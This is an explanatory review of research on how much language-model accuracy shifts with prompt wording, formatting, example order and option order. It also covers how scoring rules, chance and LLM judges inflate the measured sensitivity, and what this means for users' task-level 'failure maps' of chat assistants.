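# Prompt sensitivity and whether a chatbot's failures can be mapped by task

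## What is a task-level failure map, and what would make it reliable?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed requests using a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text will continue. People use them to check grammar, read contracts, plan holidays and add up figures, and the assistants do some of these jobs much better than others. Researchers call this unevenness a jagged frontier, because AI systems fail on some tasks that people find easy and succeed on some that people find hard (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026).

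A *failure map* describes for users where a model tends to be right and where it tends to be wrong. A task-level map organizes this by type of task. For example, it might list an assistant as reliable at unit conversion and poor at counting words. Such a map is useful only if success depends mainly on the task. That is in some doubt, because accuracy also varies with the prompt's wording and layout, the examples the user supplies, and the earlier conversation.

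### Tasks, items and phrasings

A *task* is a kind of work that a user could name, such as adding numbers. An *item* is one case within a task, such as the sum of 3913 and 92, which is 4005. A *phrasing* is one way of putting an item to the model, including its layout, such as "Add 3913 and 92" or "3913 + 92 =". *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) uses both phrasings to describe a user's bafflement when a model gets the sum wrong in words and right in symbols. The paper covers models released between 2020 and 2023, and a current assistant should not be expected to get a four-digit sum wrong. The example is still useful because the right answer is beyond dispute.

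The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it answers: the question, instructions added by the company running the assistant, any documents, any solved cases showing what the user wants (*few-shot examples*), and the earlier turns of the conversation. Two people who type "3913 + 92 =" may therefore send quite different prompts if one has just started a new conversation and the other has spent an hour discussing a mortgage.

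A *meaning-preserving change* to a prompt leaves the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much such changes affect whether the chatbot answers correctly. Many rewordings do not preserve meaning in this sense. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) compares the request "Write a toast for Taylor" with a longer one that mentions a best friend, a retirement party, a length of five minutes and a joke. The short version is an *underspecified prompt*, one that leaves out information needed for a good answer. If the longer request gets a better toast, the reason may be the added information rather than prompt sensitivity.

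### How a prompt becomes an answer

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a plain account of the process. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From the whole sequence the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

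p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Raising T spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the top-scoring ones. A component called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the computation repeats until the answer is complete.

"Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" are different sequences of tokens, so they produce different scores. Whether both end in 4005 depends on what the model has learned, because nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

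The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. Assistants commonly pick each token at random, roughly in proportion to its probability. If the tokens that spell 4005 hold 90 per cent of the probability, about one run in ten will end in some other number. Answers still vary in practice when the temperature is set to zero, so that the decoder always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to rounding. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The company sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave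 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Both statements are true, so the change in wording at that point had not made the answer wrong. Rounding matters more when the model's probability is split between tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examines these numerical effects across several kinds of hardware, reports that they have a negligible influence on tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 and a significant influence on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that puts nearly all its probability on 4005 will produce 4005 almost every time.

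An entry on a failure map therefore has to be a rate, such as "right in 95 of 100 cases", and one success or failure is weak evidence of that rate. Someone who tries the sum once in words and gets 4015, then once in symbols and gets 4005, may have found an effect of phrasing or may have had bad luck the first time. Only repeated runs of both phrasings can show which. Hydari and Iqbal add that an assistant may fetch different documents or stored memories from one run to the next, so the model can receive a different prompt even when the user types the same words.

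### What people infer without a map

Users wouldn't need a failure map if they could work out an assistant's weak spots from a little experience. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge what a model will get right. They showed survey respondents a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate for the first. The survey produced 18,972 examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU, which has exam-style questions in subjects from mathematics to law, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen to be difficult for models.

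For most random pairs of questions, respondents did not change their minds, but when they did, the pattern was regular enough to predict. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey answers to predict which pairs would shift a person's belief. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time. A simpler predictor that used only whether the previous answer was right scored 60 per cent, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69. So people already reason partly by task, though they also use other cues.

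These inferences can lead people to get worse results from a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic, one of which can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that model solve the advanced problems will also give it the simpler single-variable ones, and will end up with more errors than a user of the arithmetic-only model, even though the calculus model is at least as good on every question.

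To look for this effect in real models, the researchers took BERT's predictions of what people would believe and compared them with what eight models actually got right. They scored each case as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's predicted belief that it will, and α is the weight on mistakes. A larger α stands for a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b reaches α/(1 + α). With a threshold of 50 per cent, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569 after rescaling, against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. It still led at 90 per cent. At 95 per cent several smaller models had overtaken it, and at 99 per cent GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca had 0.392. Where mistakes are costly, then, the more capable model could do worse on the cases people would choose for it.

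That finding deserves some caution. The gap at the 99 per cent threshold is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical model of human beliefs, not from observing people choose what to delegate. Each judgement was also based on a single earlier answer, whereas a regular user would have seen hundreds. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the comparison, and newer models have long since overtaken it. But the mechanism applies to any model whose pattern of success differs from the one people expect.

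Other experiments suggest that people expect an assistant's performance to be more uniform across tasks than it is. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is surely sensible, since a better model tends to be better at many things, but in this experiment accuracy on one task was unrelated to accuracy on the next.

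A published overall score does not show users where a model is unreliable either. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic theory of when people adopt such tools, Gans (2026) argues that users need a "reliability map" but usually see only average quality. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 80 per cent of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who knew where the long spans were could avoid them. This is theory, not measurement, but it explains how a model with a respectable average score can still disappoint its users.

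### What a usable map needs

A task-level map can help only if users can recognise the tasks on it, accuracy differs between those tasks, and accuracy within a task does not depend on details that users ignore.

People can find it hard to recognise which description of a model's failures applies to a question. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses and then asked them when they would avoid using it. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its failures. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64 to 12 per cent, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that did not fit. The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so the general public might find the matching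 harder.

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether a group of items is worth a warning. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, and applied it to school mathematics problems sorted by curriculum standard. GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the threshold, which contained 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, with 11.2 per cent. These older models therefore had weak spots that could be named. GPT-4o had fewer partly because a model that makes fewer mistakes will have fewer groups above a fixed threshold.

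The best experimental evidence that an AI's accuracy should not depend on details users ignore predates chat assistants. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players gained 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 for accepting bad advice. In some versions, Marvin erred only on objects that fitted a simple rule, such as small circles, and players gradually learned when to overrule it, even if it got some of those objects right. In another version, Marvin erred on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the others. Players of this version barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a given round.

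One reason Bansal and colleagues give for why errors may look random to a user is what they call representation mismatch, where cases that differ for the model look the same to the person. Phrasing could be one such difference. To a user, "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" are the same sum, so if the model gets one right and the other wrong, it will seem to be bad at adding sometimes, for no visible reason.

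### The objection from phrasing

This possibility leads to a general argument against maps by task:

1. Whether a model answers an item correctly depends on the phrasing.
2. Users phrase the same item differently.
3. Therefore a task label does not tell a user what to expect.

Both premises are plausible. Zhou and colleagues' sum illustrates the dependence on phrasing, and Gans assumes that small changes in wording, length or formatting can change whether a model succeeds. Phrasings can vary because, as Subramonyam and colleagues point out, a chat assistant imposes no structure or convention on what people type, unlike a calculator with its fixed keys.

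The conclusion still does not follow. Correctness would depend on phrasing even if rewording changed only one answer in ten thousand, and users could ignore an effect that small. The argument also needs the premise that phrasing changes accuracy by a large amount compared with the differences between tasks, and in ways users cannot predict.

The size of the rewording effect determines whether users can rely on the map's labels. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gets 98 per cent of additions and 60 per cent of word counts right. If rewording shifts either figure by two points, the labels are still reliable. If the figures are 85 and 80 and rewording shifts them by fifteen points, the labels are nearly useless. Predictability also matters, because a known effect can be added to the map. If the assistant always did better on sums written in symbols than on sums written in words, a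 short note beside "addition" would be enough.

A failure map's reliability also depends on who is using it. Suppose 90 per cent of addition requests come out right. Every request might have the same one-in-ten chance of failing, or a tenth of users might habitually type a phrasing that always fails while everyone else gets the right sum every time. A company that counts errors across all its customers can use the 90 per cent figure in both situations, but the figure would be badly wrong for a person who habitually types the failing phrasing.

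The size of the effect is disputed. Zhou and colleagues found that larger and more heavily trained models were steadier across phrasings, though some variability remained in places. *Much Ado about Prompting* (2026) reports that when the prompt contains no solved examples, paraphrasing it has an effect of less than one percentage point for every model compared, including GPT 5.4. That figure comes from one task, classifying short text messages, and the effect could be quite different for adding numbers or summarising a contract.

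## How far does accuracy move when only wording, formatting or example order changes?

Published estimates of the change in accuracy range from less than one percentage point to more than 80. Some of that spread is due to large improvements in the models since the earliest of these experiments in 2021. Much of it comes from how researchers summarize their results as a single number.

### Three ways to summarise one set of results

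Suppose a researcher asks a model ten questions in five phrasings each. The first phrasing is the one in the published benchmark, and the results look like this:

| Phrasing | Questions the model gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 90% |
| Second | none | 100% |
| Third | 2 | 90% |
| Fourth | 3 | 90% |
| Fifth | 4 and 5 | 80% |

The *average drop* compares accuracy on the original phrasing with the mean of the others. Both are 90 per cent here, so the drop is zero. The *maximum spread* is the gap between the best and worst phrasings, which is 20 points. The strictest measure counts a question as passed only if the model gets it right in every phrasing. Only questions 6 to 10 pass, so the score is 50 per cent. Depending on the measure, one could correctly describe this model as insensitive to phrasing, moderately sensitive to it, or unreliable on half the questions.

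The most relevant number depends on the use. The average matters most to a person who asks something once, in whatever words come to mind. The spread matters to a company that runs one prompt a million times, because it may have chosen a phrasing that performs poorly. The strict score suits a hospital that needs the right answer no matter which nurse types the question.

The spread and the strict score also depend on how many phrasings the researcher tests. Extra phrasings can widen the spread but never narrow it, and they can lower the strict score but never raise it. Chance can distort both figures too. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly, whatever the question or phrasing, would get all five versions of a question right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Scoring rules may also create apparent sensitivity, so a measured effect may be larger than the true effect of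 phrasing. This is the possibility behind the title of *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025).

### Layout and separators

Formatting should affect accuracy less than wording or example order. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the capitalization, punctuation, spacing, line breaks and list numbering style of prompts. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five few-shot examples in a fixed order, and a new case to solve. In all 53 tasks, the model chose from a short list of answers.

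In one task, a model had to say whether a stereotype in a passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4 per cent with the labels "passage:" and "answer:" in the prompt, and 83 per cent when the researchers removed the two colons. Guessing among four equally common answers would get about 25 per cent, so the model was probably favouring a wrong answer in the first layout, and its low score does not mean that it could not understand the passages.

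The headline figure from this work is a 76-point spread in accuracy from changes in punctuation and spacing, found on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. It is the most extreme result from trying ten layouts per task, and the median spread was 7.5 points. A wider search over 320 layouts gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17.1 and the maximum 87.6. Even on GPT-3.5, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of about 15 points or more.

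Sclar and colleagues found little pattern in how layout affects accuracy, which makes the effect hard for users to allow for. They made two small edits in sequence, such as altering a separator and then a space, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily across the three layouts. It did so about a third of the time, as often as it would if the three results came in random order. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. The effect also depended on how answers were scored. When the output had to begin with the expected answer, 24 per cent of single edits moved accuracy by at least 5 points, but only 11 per cent did when the researchers checked which of the allowed answers the model rated most probable.

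### The wording of instructions

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded task instructions without changing the individual cases. For example, "Write a word that excludes the letter l" might become "Write a word that lacks the letter l". Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large, a small open model, by 28 per cent, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 per cent.

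The researchers had GPT-3.5 generate paraphrases and then removed the faulty ones by hand, which left roughly 200 for a typical task. The whole study covered 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. Its main concern was whether a paraphrase changes which model comes out on top. To measure that, the researchers used Kendall's W, a statistic for how far several judges agree when they rank the same things:

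W = 12 Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges, n is the number of items they rank, R_i is the sum of the ranks given to item i, and R̄ is the mean of those sums. W is 1 if the judges agree completely and close to 0 if they hardly agree. Mizrahi and colleagues treated each paraphrase as a judge that ranks the models. They got W values between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another.

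Anyone who had picked a model in 2024 from a ranking based on a single instruction therefore had reason to worry. But the main experiment used open models with at most 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. On the harder tasks, an answer also counted as right only if it matched the expected text exactly.

People who use a chat assistant normally type a whole request once, rather than writing one instruction for a hundred cases. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested paraphrases of whole requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, people corrected them, and seven models answered all eleven versions. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers, then compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the chance that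 the tested model's answer was better. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 9.4 per cent with the worst phrasing of every request and 54.9 per cent with the best, a gap of 45 points.

Cao and colleagues chose the best and worst phrasing separately for each request, so this gap is not the maximum spread that Sclar and colleagues measured. In the ten-question example above, choosing separately for each question would give 100 per cent for the best and 50 per cent for the worst, although no single phrasing beats another by more than 20 points. A user is very unlikely to hit the worst phrasing every time. Average results were much closer to those with the original wording. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 32.2 per cent with the original wording and averaged 29.2 per cent across all eleven versions. ChatGPT did slightly better on average than with the original wording.

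There seems to be no general list of phrasings to avoid. Cao and colleagues ranked the phrasings by how well each of the seven models performed with them. The rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's W was 0.24, where 1 is complete agreement), and hardly any phrasing was the worst for every model. Random variation in the answers would also lower W, so the models' true agreement may be somewhat higher.

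The gaps of 76 and 45 points, the numbers most likely to alarm a reader, are extremes, and both come from models that are now several generations old.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes both words and grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested each change separately on 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without few-shot examples.

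One of their questions describes Abraham Maslow's view that some motives are more imperative to survival than others, and asks which approach expresses this. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the version with a new sentence structure, the idea comes first and the sentence ends "was proposed by Abraham Maslow". In the version with synonyms, "motives" becomes "motivations", "imperative" becomes "crucial", and the right answer becomes "Ladder of necessities".

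On the exam-style questions of MMLU, new sentence structures lowered accuracy by 1.64 points on average, and synonyms lowered it by 7.72. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of language. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation: some synonyms replaced terms the reader needs, which changed the meaning of the question. In the Maslow question, "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory, became "Ladder of necessities", and a psychology student might well hesitate over that. One of the wrong options, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit", which is even harder to recognize. The researchers had told the model that wrote the synonyms to keep specialist terms, but it evidently did not always do so.

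Results from a second benchmark, SQuAD, fit this explanation. The model has to find the answer in a passage, and the researchers left that answer unchanged. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points on a measure of overlap with the right answer, and new sentence structures lowered them by 2.7, so most of the difference between the two disappeared. On a set of clinical cases scored out of 50, the drops were 1.25 and 0.54 points respectively. The MMLU figure of 1.64 points is probably a better estimate than 7.72 of how much harmless rewording affects the models in this study.

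The average drop shows that rewording has little effect on a published score. Many individual results can still change, because questions that go wrong after rewording cancel out others that come right. The model rankings also barely changed on MMLU, where the correlation between old and new rankings was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure. It was lower on the other two benchmarks, between 0.87 and 0.93.

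Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, applied similar changes to 100 medical exam questions and argues that clinicians cannot rely on models whose advice shifts with minor rewording. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2 per cent to 96.1 when words were replaced with synonyms and to 94.2 when sentences were restructured. The paper appeared in June 2026, but GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and two of the other four models are medical versions of BERT, which dates from 2018. Some of the rewording is also doubtful. "Pyrexia" is a fair synonym for "fever", but "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body, became "stethoscope". The fall of 3 to 5 points is therefore weak evidence about the assistants that patients and doctors use now.

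### The order of few-shot examples

Reordering the solved examples in a prompt can change accuracy a lot. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took four labelled reviews, such as "Review: the greatest musicians. Sentiment: positive" and "Review: redundant concept. Sentiment: negative", and tried all 24 possible orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85 per cent, while others gave around 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

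Most of the bad example orders made the model label far too many reviews positive or far too many negative. The researchers could not find a pattern in the good orders. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent on the next size down. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders. The largest GPT-3's accuracy on reviews varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but on a task called Subj the standard deviation was 7.3 points.

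Newer models vary much less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, with 500 test cases, on tasks from sorting news articles to solving mathematics problems. The standard deviation across orders averaged about 2 points. It was 2.3 for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, and 1.6 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. When the examples were replaced instead of reordered, the average was only slightly higher, at 2.3 points.

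A standard deviation of 2 points can't be compared directly with the spreads that Sclar and colleagues reported, which measure the gap between the best and worst scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten example orders will typically be about three standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 2 points corresponds to a spread of about 6. That is close to the median spread of 7.5 points for layout on the older models. The clearest change since 2021 is in the extreme cases, as an order that reduces accuracy to chance should now be rare on tasks like these.

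Li and colleagues also found that a developer can pick a good example order by testing candidates on a few hundred cases with known answers. That order helps only on the task it was tested on. For example, the best order for one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on another. Such testing is useful to a company building a product on a model, but less so to someone typing into a chat window, who will rarely supply solved examples.

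### The order of answer options

Multiple-choice questions add another arbitrary choice, the order of the options. If a question asks for the largest planet and offers A) Mars, B) Venus, C) Earth and D) Jupiter, swapping Mars and Venus leaves the right answer at D.

*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) put the correct answer at D in every question, swapped the first two options along with their contents, and found that models' answers changed by more than chance would explain. The gaps in accuracy were larger for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4. But *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) found GPT-4 notably sensitive to the order of options across five sets of questions. The average drop in accuracy may be modest. Alkaeed cites a test by Guan and colleagues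 in which reordering the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8 per cent.

Option order affects benchmark scores more directly than everyday use, because few people give an assistant lettered options. The closest everyday case might be a user who pastes in four quotes from builders and asks which is best. It is unclear whether the exam results carry over to that request.

### When every version has to succeed

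The small average effects in recent work might suggest that the problem is nearly over. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, reached a less comfortable result by using the strictest summary. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a computer program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. To each request they added nine close relatives, which they call cousin prompts. Their measure is

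reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k versions of a request, and 0 otherwise,

averaged over all the requests. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. GPT-5 scored 95.9 per cent on those originals. Its reliable@10 was 78.4 per cent, so it failed at least one version of more than a fifth of the requests.

Not all of that fall comes from phrasing. One original request is for a blog post on how to get a good night's sleep, "with at least 400 words". Three of its nine cousins only rephrase it, for example as a request for "a blog-style article" on the same subject with the same minimum. Three add a requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The other three change the requirement or the task itself, for example by changing the length to "around 450 words". That change makes it a new item, quite possibly a harder one, because the post can now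 be too long as well as too short.

When Dong and colleagues counted only the original and its three rephrasings, GPT-5 passed all four versions of 90.4 per cent of the requests. On this measure, rephrasing therefore lowers accuracy by about 5.5 points, not 17.5. Some of that drop may have little to do with the meaning of the words. In a separate test, the researchers sent each original prompt to four open models ten times with random token choice. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 92.1 per cent on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all ten for only 85.6 per cent of prompts. Its reliable@10 was 71.0, so the cousin prompts caused more failures than repetition did.

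If GPT-5 passed each version with a probability of 95.9 per cent and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten versions of only about 66 per cent of the requests. It actually passed all ten for 78.4 per cent. Its failures must therefore be concentrated on certain requests, unless the cousins are on average easier than the originals, which seems unlikely given the added requirements.

How far the score falls depends heavily on the type of requirement. On requests that specify a number of words, GPT-5 fell from an accuracy of 96.0 per cent to a reliable@10 of 88.0, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 83.1 to 40.0. A user who saw Qwen3-32B meet a word limit once would have had little reason to expect the same after a small change to the request. GPT-5's score fell only from 99.5 to 97.3 when the request was for a title in a particular format, but from 80.4 to 44.0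 when the whole answer had to be in capital letters.

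## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring rules and chance?

A model can seem more sensitive to phrasing than it is, because the scoring rule may accept a right answer in one format and reject it in another, or because the model's answers may vary by chance. Better scoring removes much of the reported variation in average accuracy. But answers to individual questions still change, and researchers who run each phrasing only once cannot tell whether the phrasing or chance changed them.

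### How a right answer loses marks

Researchers often use *log-likelihood scoring* for multiple-choice questions. The model never writes an answer. Instead, the researcher computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The score of option k is

score(k) = Σ_t log p(a_t | prompt, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

where a_1, a_2 and so on are the tokens of that option. If the options are the letters A to D, the score is just the log probability that each letter comes next.

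Suppose a question asks for the largest planet, and Jupiter is option D. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model might put 95 per cent of its probability on the letter D. If it ends with "Which of these do you prefer?", the most likely reply might be "The largest planet is Jupiter", so the model puts 95 per cent on "The" and almost nothing on any letter, perhaps 0.02 per cent on A and 0.01 per cent on D. The scoring rule compares only the letters' probabilities, so it picks A and marks the model wrong.

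*Rigid answer matching* lets the model write its answer, then compares the text with the expected answer by a fixed rule. *Flaw or Artifact?* gives an example from NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, where the expected answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". The rule ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and then counts shared words. Half of the model's words appear in the expected answer (precision, P), and half of the expected words appear in the model's answer (recall, R). The score is

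F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.5

so a completely correct answer gets half marks. If another phrasing leads the model to write "50 years", it gets full marks, and its accuracy appears to depend on the phrasing.

### Marking with a judge instead of a rule

*Flaw or Artifact?*, published in September 2025, measured how much of the variation disappears when an LLM judge does the marking. It tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Each benchmark had 12 templates, which are fixed wordings into which each question is inserted. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, their option labels ("[A]" or "Option 1", for example) and the reply they asked for. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

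The biggest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

Model rankings became steadier too. The researchers compared the rankings under each pair of templates using Spearman's correlation:

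ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8. The average would be 0.92 if about two in five pairs of templates differed by one such swap and the rest ranked the models identically.

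The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper also reports 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes three commercial models missing from the log-likelihood result. The choice between similar small models on hard questions still depended a good deal on the template.

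A fixed scoring rule can work well if it treats equivalent answers as the same. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers used a rule that simplifies expressions before comparing them. The rank correlation was 0.96 with both the rule and the judge.

They also tested two older models to see whether newer ones were simply less sensitive to the template. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 per cent. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may therefore come from better scoring. That doesn't justify dismissing all the early results, because the few-shot examples that Sclar and colleagues used showed the expected answer format, which should have made mismatches of this kind less common.

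### Unreadable answers

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured separately whether a program could read an answer and whether the answer was right. Four open models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, in five formats and with five runs per format, for a total of 140,000 answers. One format asked for the bare answer and another for JSON, a data format that other software can read. The rest asked for labelled fields or for some reasoning before the answer. Mehta calculated two numbers for each model and benchmark:

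FSI = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy across the formats

PSI = highest parseability − lowest parseability across the formats

Parseability is the share of outputs from which the scoring program could extract an answer. The averages over the seven benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

| Model | FSI (accuracy) | PSI (parseability) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
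| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did worst when prompted for JSON. The prompt forbade Markdown, the markup that chat assistants use for headings and code, but 85.3 per cent of Phi-4's outputs began with a Markdown code marker. Its accuracy was 0.7 per cent, and could not have been higher than 2.8 per cent even if every answer was correct, because the program could read only that share of the outputs.

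Across all combinations of model, benchmark and format, a 10-point rise in parseability went with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy, after allowing for differences in all three. Part of this link is automatic, because Mehta counted every unreadable output as wrong. Mehta also cut off each output after 24 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so some unreadable outputs may just have been unfinished.

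Whether this counts as a real failure depends on who needs the answer. A person reading a chat would hardly notice a stray code marker. A company whose software reads the output would lose almost every answer, and should use a setting that forces valid JSON, as Mehta recommends. A failure map for ordinary users should leave such cases out, because the model can answer those questions.

### Judges are sensitive to phrasing too

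An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so the wording of its instructions could affect the marks it gives. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this on 25 judges and 880 items. One instruction was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Its reworded partner was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The researchers also sent each judge an identical instruction twice, and defined the cost of rewording as

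ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

where JSS_para is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, and JSS_rep is the share that get the same verdict when the wording does not change.

Rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. The reduction was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Much of this came from the width of the scale, since the reduction shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low".

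Comparing an answer with a known correct one should be easier than any of these tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models do this for 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. The judges were right 96.5 per cent of the time, although this slightly overstates their accuracy because their own consensus determined the correct verdict for most answers. Varying the detail of the judges' instructions changed 2.5 per cent of verdicts overall and 17.5 per cent on the 47 most ambiguous answers. Detailed instructions also made the judges stricter. With the shortest instructions, 81 per cent of their mistakes were acceptances of a wrong answer, compared with 52 per cent with the longest.

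Judges are much less steady when choosing between two good answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to make the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Setting the temperature to zero cut minority verdicts to 2.8 per cent for one judge and 7.9 per cent for the other. The test was hard because the paired answers were deliberately close in quality and their order varied at random.

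These findings cast some doubt on the 45-point gap that Cao and colleagues reported. Their judge also compared pairs of answers, and any noise in its verdicts would have pushed the best and worst scores further apart.

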